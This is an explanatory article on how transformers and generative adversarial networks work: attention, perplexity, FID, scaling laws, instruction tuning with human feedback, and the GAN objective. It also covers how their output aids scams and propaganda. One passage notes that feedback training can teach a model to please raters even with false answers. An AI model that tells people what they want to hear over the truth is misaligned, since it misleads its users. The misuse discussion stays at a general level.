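# Transformers and generative adversarial networks: how they came to lead in machine-written text and synthetic images, and how their output is misused

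## What is a generative model, and how is one judged better than another?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as sentences, photographs or recordings of speech. Around 2020, two kinds drew most of the attention. Transformers, introduced in 2017, wrote text that many readers thought a person had written. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, introduced in 2014, made photographs of people who did not exist. Both also let swindlers and propagandists produce convincing material cheaply.

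### Networks, training and sampling

Transformers and GANs are both built from neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Each step multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable values called parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A large language model has billions of parameters. Engineers choose the order and shape of the steps, but nobody sets the parameters by hand.

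Training sets the model's parameters. The program starts with random values, computes its output for a few training examples, and scores the result with a formula called the loss, which is high when the output is bad. The program then uses calculus to find, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. It moves each parameter a little in that direction and repeats the process with fresh examples, often hundreds of thousands of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, finds parameters that give a low loss, whatever the loss measures, so much of the difference between generative models comes from the choice of loss.

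A generative model has to learn a distribution, which is a rule for how probable each possible item is. For example, a program can estimate an average and a spread from ten thousand measured heights. It can then sample from the resulting bell curve, meaning draw a height at random. The new height is plausible but may belong to nobody in the original group. The same principle applies to photographs, but with far more numbers. A colour picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high is a list of 196,608 values. Almost all such lists look like static, so the model has to concentrate its probability on the tiny share that look like photographs.

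Language models do this one piece at a time. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text.

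A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell such pictures from real ones. The discriminator's output serves as the generator's loss, so a GAN never computes the probability of an image. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) presents this as the attraction of GANs, because they can learn complex models for which training on probabilities is infeasible. Without those probabilities, however, the usual score for text can't be used to judge a GAN's pictures.

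### A network design and a training method

A transformer is a network design and a GAN is a way of training networks, so a system can be both. In a transformer, each position in a sequence draws on the others through an operation called attention, whatever loss is used to train it. A GAN trains two networks against each other, and the term doesn't specify their design.

The first GANs used fully connected networks, in which every number in one layer feeds every number in the next, and could make only small images. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, then became standard for years. *TransGAN* (Jiang, Chang and Wang, 2021) removed the convolutions and built both the generator and the discriminator from transformers alone. Its results on small celebrity portraits were about as good as those of the best GANs of the day. When Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) enlarged such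 a system without other changes in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, the early layers of the generator contributed little and training became unstable. They fixed this by supervising the intermediate layers directly and using smaller training steps as the network grew wider.

Some systems combine GANs and transformers. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a two-stage system in which a component trained as a GAN converts between pictures and tokens, and a transformer writes the sequence of tokens.

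People probably named transformers and GANs together mainly because each was the famous example in its own medium, and the output of both had become able to pass for real at about the same time. In September 2021, a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University, reviewed the previous five years of progress. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* called GANs a major breakthrough and singled out neural language models in its account of text. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) grouped text, audio and images together because people had trouble telling the synthetic from the real in some constrained uses.

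Even experts used the terms loosely. A caption in AI100's *SQ1. What are some examples of pictures that reflect important progress* associates "GAN technology" with images and "transformer technology" with text, and gives DALL-E, OpenAI's program for making pictures from written descriptions, as an example of the two combined. But DALL-E contained no GAN and generated its pictures with a transformer. According to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), OpenAI's paper on the system, a separate network called a discrete variational autoencoder compressed each picture into a grid of 1,024 tokens, and the transformer, trained much like a language model, learned to predict those tokens as a continuation of the caption's tokens.

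The U.S. Congress used the terms even more loosely in its *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), which refers to what GANs produce as "otherwise known as deepfakes". Strictly, a deepfake shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The portraits that made GANs famous are synthetic faces, which belong to nobody, and other methods can make deepfakes too. The difference matters for any claim about harm, because only a deepfake has a victim in the picture.

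### Perplexity

The standard score for a language model is perplexity. A tester takes a text, ideally one that was not in the training data, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average negative log is log 4, so the perplexity is 4. As *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a perplexity of k means that the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among k equally likely options. A perfect score is 1.

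Perplexity does not measure truth, and a fluent falsehood can be very predictable. Scores are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on the training data and on how each model splits words into tokens. A model that uses smaller tokens makes more predictions per sentence, many of them easy. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) therefore compares perplexities only within one family of models that share both data and vocabulary, and even there calls them comparable "to some degree".

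Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so it can favour the less accurate of two models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically for yes-or-no questions that a model always answers with the same confidence. In that setting, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% sure has a perplexity of about 2.0, no better than tossing a coin. A model that is right only 80% of the time, and always 80% sure, has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of about 1.65.

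Veličković and colleagues also proved a result about copying long strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type can copy some endlessly extendable string correctly and with complete certainty, then it copies other strings wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity shrinks towards zero, the perfect score. This happens largely because the logarithm of perplexity is an average, so one wrong digit among thousands barely changes it. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, when they compared a run of zeros with a run of zeros ending in a single one, though those measurements were noisy.

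Low perplexity does not guarantee good prose either. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues found that a sampling method that allows some less likely tokens produced better text than methods that search for the most probable continuation.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

Image generators need a different kind of score because there is no single correct picture to compare an invented face with. Testers instead compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, usually using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A lower FID is better.

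The calculation passes both sets through Inception-v3, a network that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Just before its final classification, this network represents each image as a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. The tester computes the average of each feature and the covariances, which record how widely the features vary and how they vary together. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images for this. The score is the distance between the two summaries:

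FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The μ terms are the averages, the Σ terms are the covariance matrices, r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For example, a single feature might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real data, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 in the generated data. The squared difference of the means is 0.25. The variances are 1 and 0.64, so the trace term is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.04. The FID is the sum of the two, 0.29.

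Heusel and colleagues tested FID by distorting photographs in stages, with blur, noise, swirls, black rectangles and other changes. FID rose at each stage. The older Inception Score, which does not use the real images, sometimes stayed flat or improved as the distortion increased.

FID also has a weakness: it does not distinguish a generator with too little variety from one with too much. In the one-feature example, the second part would again be 0.04 if the generated data had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.8. Too little variety is a well-known failing of GANs, called mode collapse.

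A more serious weakness is that FID depends only on averages and covariances, which can be the same for very different sets of images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until their averages and covariances matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs that Chen had held back.

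Real photographs scored 58.6 against other real photographs because the sample was small. In another of Chen's comparisons, two sets of real images scored 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. FID scores from tests with different numbers of images should therefore not be compared.

The choice of features also matters. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that a network trained to recognise objects learns to disregard changes in texture and sharpness that people notice. Faces are especially difficult because ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, found that the Inception features of portraits centred on hats, microphones and sunglasses more than on the faces. When they selected a subset of one GAN's portraits whose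 predicted ImageNet categories matched those of the real photographs, the FID improved from 2.81 to 2.65 with no change to the generator. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a finding that FID underrates faces made by diffusion models (which form an image by removing noise in steps) compared with human judges. Ranking face generators by FID alone may therefore misjudge the quality of the faces.

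By 2026, many generators also scored better on FID than real photographs do. On the standard ImageNet test, where lower is better, real photographs kept out of the reference set score 1.68, and many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained a generator directly on the FID formula and reached 0.72. People can still tell generated images from real photographs despite these scores. When the same researchers averaged the comparison over six feature networks, on a scale where real photographs score 1, their best result was 1.89.

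*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) concludes that such criticisms clarify that FID is a convenient approximation but don't make it useless. That seems fair, because a drop from 40 to 5 under the same test conditions almost certainly reflects better pictures, though a difference of a few tenths near the bottom of the scale is weak evidence that a viewer would notice any change.

### What "dominant" and "misuse" mean

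A kind of model can be called dominant because it has the best scores, attracts the most research, or is used the most, and one kind may not lead in all three. Hyun and colleagues reported an FID of 2.18 for their transformer-based GAN, the best in their comparison among models trained from scratch that make an image in a single pass. A diffusion model in the same comparison scored better, at 1.35, but needed 250 steps per image, so which of them leads depends on whether speed counts.

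Patents are one rough measure of research effort. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2026) called large language models the dominant type of generative AI, based on 14,100 patent families published in 2025, compared with 5,200 for GANs and fewer for diffusion models. But patent counts reflect what applicants thought worth protecting, and are little help in identifying which programs made the images in circulation. For misuse, everyday availability probably matters most, because ascammer who needs a profile photograph wants a tool that is cheap, quick and good enough, and doesn't benefit from a tiny improvement in FID.

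Misuse here means using generated material for deception, fraud, harassment or covert persuasion. Whether a use counts as misuse depends on its purpose, not the technique. AI100 listed fabricated sexual images of a specific victim and profiles of invented people used to gain access to services, but it also noted that GANs can produce artificial medical scans for training diagnostic software, which is not misuse. Persuasion counts when the people behind it hide their part in it, as in an influence operation that runs invented commentators. A campaign that puts its own name on a machine-written leaflet is doing ordinary politics. Passing on a chatbot's false statement in good faith is not misuse either. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a small company that sells a genuine product but fills its "our team" page with synthetic faces.

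## How does a transformer write text, and why did it replace earlier designs?

A language model writes one token at a time, and in nearly all of today's models a transformer computes the probabilities for each next token. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) while working on translation at Google. Their system had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has only a decoder, as do most language models since.

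### From text to vectors

Suppose the text so far is "The dogs that chased the cat". The program first splits it into tokens. GPT-3 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which a common word is usually one token and a rare word is usually several. For simplicity, assume that each of these six words is one token.

The model then looks up each token in a table that lists a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. This vector, called the token's embedding, has 512 numbers in the standard model of 2017 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Training sets these numbers along with all the other parameters, and words with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors. At this point "cat" has the same vector in every sentence, but later steps change it to reflect the words around it.

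A transformer needs a separate way to represent word order, because shuffling the earlier words would not change the result of a single attention step for the last word. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a second vector to each embedding, which depends only on the token's position. They built it from sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths, so that every position gets its own pattern. When they let the model learn the position vectors during training instead, the translations were almost exactly as good.

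### Attention

A likely next word is "were", because the subject of the sentence is "dogs". But "dogs" is four words back, and the nearest noun, "cat", is singular. The attention step brings information from "dogs" to the end of the sentence.

The model multiplies the vector at each position by three grids of parameters, called matrices, to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys of the available positions. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. For all positions together, the formula is:

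Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one per row, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. A dot product is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries.

For example, if the query is (2, 0) and three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the dot products are 2, 0 and 2. Since d is 2, the model divides them by √2, which gives scores of 1.41, 0 and 1.41. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 4.11, 1 and 4.11, and divides each result by their total, 9.23. The weights are about 0.45, 0.11 and 0.45, so the first and third tokens each count about four times as much as the second. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), the output is their weighted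 average, about (1.34, 1.00).

In the sentence about the dogs, training might produce a query at "cat" that matches the key at "dogs", and a value at "dogs" that marks the subject as plural. Such a match develops without anyone programming it, because it lowers the loss on the many training sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject.

The division by √d matters more in real models, where keys are longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 entries, as in the 2017 model, its standard deviation is 8. A token that scores 8 points higher than another gets nearly 3,000 times the weight, and small changes to the parameters then hardly affect the weights. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would stall training. Dividing by √d brings the standard deviation back to 1.

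A decoder also needs a causal mask, which stops each position from using later ones. Before the softmax, the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. If the query in the example belonged to the second token, the mask would exclude the third, and the weights would be 0.80, 0.20 and 0. The mask makes training efficient because the model can predict the next token at every position of a passage in one pass, without using any of the answers. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, so one passage of that length supplied about 2,000 training examples.

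One set of weights can produce only one average, but interpreting a word may require several kinds of information. Transformers therefore run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices, and combine the results. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads. On their translation test, a single head scored 0.9 points lower than the best setting, though too many heads also lowered the score. In the examples they published, several heads connected "making" with the distant words "more difficult", and two appeared to connect "its" with the noun it stood for.

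### From attention to the next word

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately. It expands the vector to four times its length, replaces negative numbers with zero and shrinks the vector back. Attention and the feed-forward network together form a layer. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so information from early layers can carry through to later ones. The 2017 decoder had six layers and GPT-3 has 96.

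Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters in a standard transformer, excluding the embeddings, as about 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the vector at each position. Attention accounts for 4 of the 12 and the feed-forward networks for 8. For GPT-3, the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion, close to the official 175 billion.

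After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose only three tokens are possible, and the model gives "were" a probability of 0.6, "had" 0.3 and "ran" 0.1. During training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be 0.51 if that token was "were" and 2.30 if it was "ran". The right answers are already in the text, so developers can train on billions of web pages without paying anyone to label them.

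Users can often adjust how random the choice of the next token is. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the probability of the likeliest tokens relative to the rest. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen share of the total probability. With a share of 0.9, "ran" drops out and the program picks "were" two times in three. Because the choice is random, the same request can produce a thousand different texts.

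The parts have changed little since. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, notes how similar recent models are in structure to GPT-2 from 2019. Many now encode position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding a vector at the start. Many also replace each feed-forward network with a collection of smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

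### What recurrent networks did badly

Before 2017, the best systems for translation and language modelling were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the current token.

This made training slow. The state at the thousandth token depends on the state at the 999th, so a computer cannot calculate both at the same time. The graphics processors (GPUs) used for training are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and calculating states one after another leaves much of that capacity unused. Processing many texts side by side helps, but Vaswani and colleagues noted that limited memory restricts this when the texts are long.

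Recurrent networks also tended to lose information over long distances. For the word "dogs" to affect a verb much later in a text, the hidden state has to retain information about it through every update in between. During training, the correction signal has to travel back through the same updates. If each one multiplied the signal by 0.9, only about half a percent would remain after 50 steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, partly solved the problem by adding gates that can leave parts of the state unchanged.

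By 2014, researchers had added attention to recurrent translation systems so that the network could draw directly on any word of the source sentence. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In a transformer, attention connects any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are in the text, and during training the model processes all positions at once. It still writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

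Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data, both with passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters did. They fell behind on later tokens, as one would expect if the transformers' advantage came from using distant context.

Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Ignoring constant factors, an attention layer of width 512 takes about 1.3 million multiplications for a 50-token sentence, while a recurrent layer of the same width takes about 13 million. For a 5,000-token document, the attention layer takes about 13 billion and the recurrent layer about 1.3 billion. Vaswani and colleagues were translating single sentences, for which attention took less computation.

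Long texts also take up memory, because a model stores the keys and values of every earlier token while writing so that it does not have to compute them again. To save memory, developers often have several heads share one set of keys and values. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six layers use only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Some 2026 models go further and replace part of the attention with updated forms of recurrence. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) add in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that a model may not use a long text reliably even if it fits, since more tokens also mean more irrelevant matches.

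### From translation to GPT-3

The first evidence for the transformer came from a standard translation test scored with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with human ones. The larger model of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier result, which came from several models working together. Training it took three and a half days on eight GPUs, which the researchers estimated was about an eighth of the computation used for one of the strongest earlier systems, Google's combination of recurrent models. Their smaller model trained in 12 hours and still beat every earlier published result on that language pair.

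Over the next three years, researchers found that a transformer trained on ordinary text could be adapted to many tasks. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used an encoder that draws on the words both before and after each position, and trained it to fill in hidden words. They then added one output layer per task and continued training on examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. BERT set records on eleven language tasks and scored 80.5% on the GLUE collection of tests, 7.7 points above the previous best. However, it is poorly suited to writing from left to right, because it was built for understanding text and relies on the words on both sides.

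OpenAI's GPT series used the transformer's decoder, which generates text. The first model, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion, and OpenAI released it in stages because of concerns about misuse. It was trained on text from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. OpenAI had filtered the text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and Brown and colleagues report that GPT-2 could translate between the two languages to some degree. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-2 showed the potential of using one model for many tasks without changing its parameters.

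GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of its training examples came from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, which OpenAI had filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from web pages popular on Reddit, books and Wikipedia. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), OpenAI built a much larger model because it had found that perplexity kept falling as GPT-2 grew.

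The main discovery was that users could set GPT-3 a new task by putting examples in the prompt, the text they give the model to continue. After "bread: pain, cheese: fromage, apple:", the most probable next word is "pomme". The examples change only the text from which the model computes its next prediction, not its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and tested it with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

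On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score beat systems fine-tuned for the task, including one that could look up documents. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4% with many examples, compared with a previous best of 68.0%, but it did worse with one example (72.5%) than with none (76.2%). It also scored well below fine-tuned models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google search questions, and did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another.

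Some of the test questions were also in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. When Brown and colleagues rescored the model on only the clean questions, most results barely changed, so the overlap probably does not explain the main finding. They were less sure whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or only uses them to identify a task it already met in training. In translation, the model must mostly be drawing on its training, since three word pairs are too few to learn French from. For tasks such as using a newly invented word, learning from the prompt seems more likely.

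Over longer passages, GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and became less coherent. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Even so, readers in OpenAI's tests had difficulty telling its short news articles from human ones.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had good reason to expect that a larger model would be better. Earlier in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

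L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L is the average loss per token and N is the number of parameters. The formula holds when there is plenty of training data. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, a cut of about 16%, and doubling them cuts it by about 5%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a modest cut in loss can mean a large cut in perplexity. If the loss starts at 3.0, a 16% cut lowers the perplexity from about 20 to 12.

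The same formula implies that halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss followed similar curves as the amount of data and computation grew. The network's proportions mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Developers could therefore predict the benefit of a larger model before paying to train it, and they did not need a new design to get that benefit. When Brown and colleagues extended the range of computation a hundredfold with GPT-3, the loss departed only slightly from the curve.

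These curves summarize experiments, and nobody has derived them from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, calls them local models because different settings give different slopes. The formula above can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero, but text is never fully predictable, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged.

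They also recommended using a fixed amount of computation to train a very large model on relatively little data, which turned out to be bad advice. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years, developers trained most of the largest models, including GPT-3, on around 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

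Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times as much computation, both should grow about 3.2 times. They gave two reasons why Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different result. First, Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training steps shrink over time, for all their runs. They took the results of shorter training from the middle of longer runs, when the steps were still too large for the best result, and this made training on less data look worse than it was. Second, many of their models were very small.

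To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored higher on nearly every test, including 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. This was only one comparison at large scale, but the gap was wide and consistent. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on Chinchilla's better perplexity, because a larger training set is more likely to contain the test passages.

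The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than 2. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget, and a developer also has to pay every time someone uses the model. Developers have often chosen to train a smaller model for longer than the rule suggests, which costs more in training but makes the model cheaper to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule suggests.

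### How a text predictor came to follow requests

A model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably do what a user asks. Given the prompt "Write a polite letter to my landlord about the broken heating", it might write the letter, but it might instead write another exercise if its training data contained many lists of writing exercises. GPT-3 users had to work around this by arranging their prompts so that the answer they wanted was the most likely continuation.

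Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI dealt with the problem. The company hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps. It called the resulting models InstructGPT.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests. They had made up most of these requests themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such prompts, using the ordinary next-token loss. Training on requests paired with good answers is known as instruction tuning.
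2. The contractors ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give an answer a score that predicts how much people will like it.
3. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

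The reward model turns rankings into scores by treating each ranking as a set of contests between two answers. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when one answer leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices. One advantage of ranking answers over writing examples is that people can often recognise a better answer faster than they can write one.

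The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with helpful examples in the prompt about 71% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still invented facts, gave long and evasive answers to simple questions, and failed to detect when a question rested on a false assumption.

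The people judging these answers were mostly the same contractors whose preferences had shaped the model, which could have inflated the results. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with contractors who had supplied no training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Even so, the method trains a model to please a particular group of people, who may not share other people's preferences and may like answers that are false.

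The choice of requests also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with instructions, and the contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to both versions. Many research datasets consist of classification tasks or short questions, while about 46% of the custom

 requests in OpenAI's sample asked for a piece of writing.

OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, but added conversations to the training data. Others have since simplified the procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several methods that skip the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model using pairs of better and worse answers.

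### The abilities that misuse later drew on

Training a model to predict the next token mainly rewards fluency. Awkward grammar is improbable in most contexts, so a well-trained model seldom produces it. A scammer writing in a foreign language can therefore use a model to avoid the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that used to help readers recognize a scam.

A model also needs no special feature to imitate a style, because predicting how a text continues requires picking up on its tone and vocabulary. If someone pastes a few of a manager's emails into the prompt, the most likely continuation is another email in the same style. In-context learning made this possible without programming, and after instruction tuning a plain request was often enough.

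Models can translate because their training text contains a mix of languages. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though the data for its extra training was mostly English. One person can therefore write for audiences whose languages they don't speak. The same model can also hold a conversation, because a dialogue is a text in which two speakers take turns. Its replies depend on as much of the conversation as fits in its context, so unlike a mass mailing, it can answer objections and follow up on personal details.

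Finally, a trained model needs very little computation to write each text. By the rule Kaplan and colleagues used, writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. GPT-3 therefore needs about 175 trillion operations to write a 500-token email, and training it took as much computation as writing nearly two billion such emails. The developer pays for that training once, so a user pays only for the emails. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, whose output people preferred to GPT-3's, needs less than a hundredth as much computation per token.

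Brown and colleagues expected these abilities to help with spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), misinformation and fraudulent essays, because these had all depended on people writing convincing text. In 2020 they thought unreliability was still an obstacle. If a propaganda account posts nonsense even 1% of the time, someone has to check every post, which limits how many accounts one person can run. Training with human feedback reduced this problem, because a model that follows instructions more reliably needs less checking, whatever the instructions are for.

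## How does a GAN learn to make a photograph of a person who does not exist?

A network that generates faces has no correct image to copy, because no photograph of the invented person exists, whereas a language model can learn from the token that came next. Training the network to match real photographs pixel by pixel produces blur. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the example of a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head. The head could be in several slightly different positions, and the prediction with the lowest average error is the average of them all, where the ears almost vanish and the eyes blur.

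In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) replaced the pixel comparison with the output of a discriminator. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving in response to the other.

### The objective and the training loop

Let G(z) be the picture that the generator makes from a latent vector z, and let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a picture x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity, V:

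min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real pictures x in the first term and over latent vectors z in the second. Suppose D gives a real picture 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until D gives its picture 0.6, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. Training the discriminator raises V and training the generator lowers it, so mathematicians call this a minimax game.

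The two kinds of training alternate:

1. The program draws a batch of latent vectors, generates a picture from each, and takes an equal number of real pictures from the training set.
2. It moves the discriminator's parameters one small step in the direction that raises V, leaving the generator alone.
3. It draws new latent vectors and generates new pictures. Working backwards through the discriminator, it computes how a change to each pixel would alter the verdict, and from that how a change to each of the generator's parameters would. It then moves the generator one step in the direction that lowers V.
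4. It repeats the process, often for millions of pictures.

The generator never receives a real photograph and learns about faces only through the discriminator's gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one, the option that takes the least computation. After training, developers usually discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

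### The best possible discriminator

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(x) be the density of real pictures at x, meaning roughly how common pictures like x are in the real data, and let p_g(x) be the same for generated pictures. The picture x then contributes this much to V:

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

To find the value of D(x) that makes this largest, set the derivative to zero. That gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and solving for D(x) gives:

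D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If the densities at some point are 0.3 for real pictures and 0.1 for generated ones, the discriminator's best output is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In an equal mixture of real and generated pictures, three out of four at that point would be real. Other outputs contribute less to V: the contribution is −0.225 at 0.75, compared with −0.277 at 0.5 and −0.262 at 0.9.

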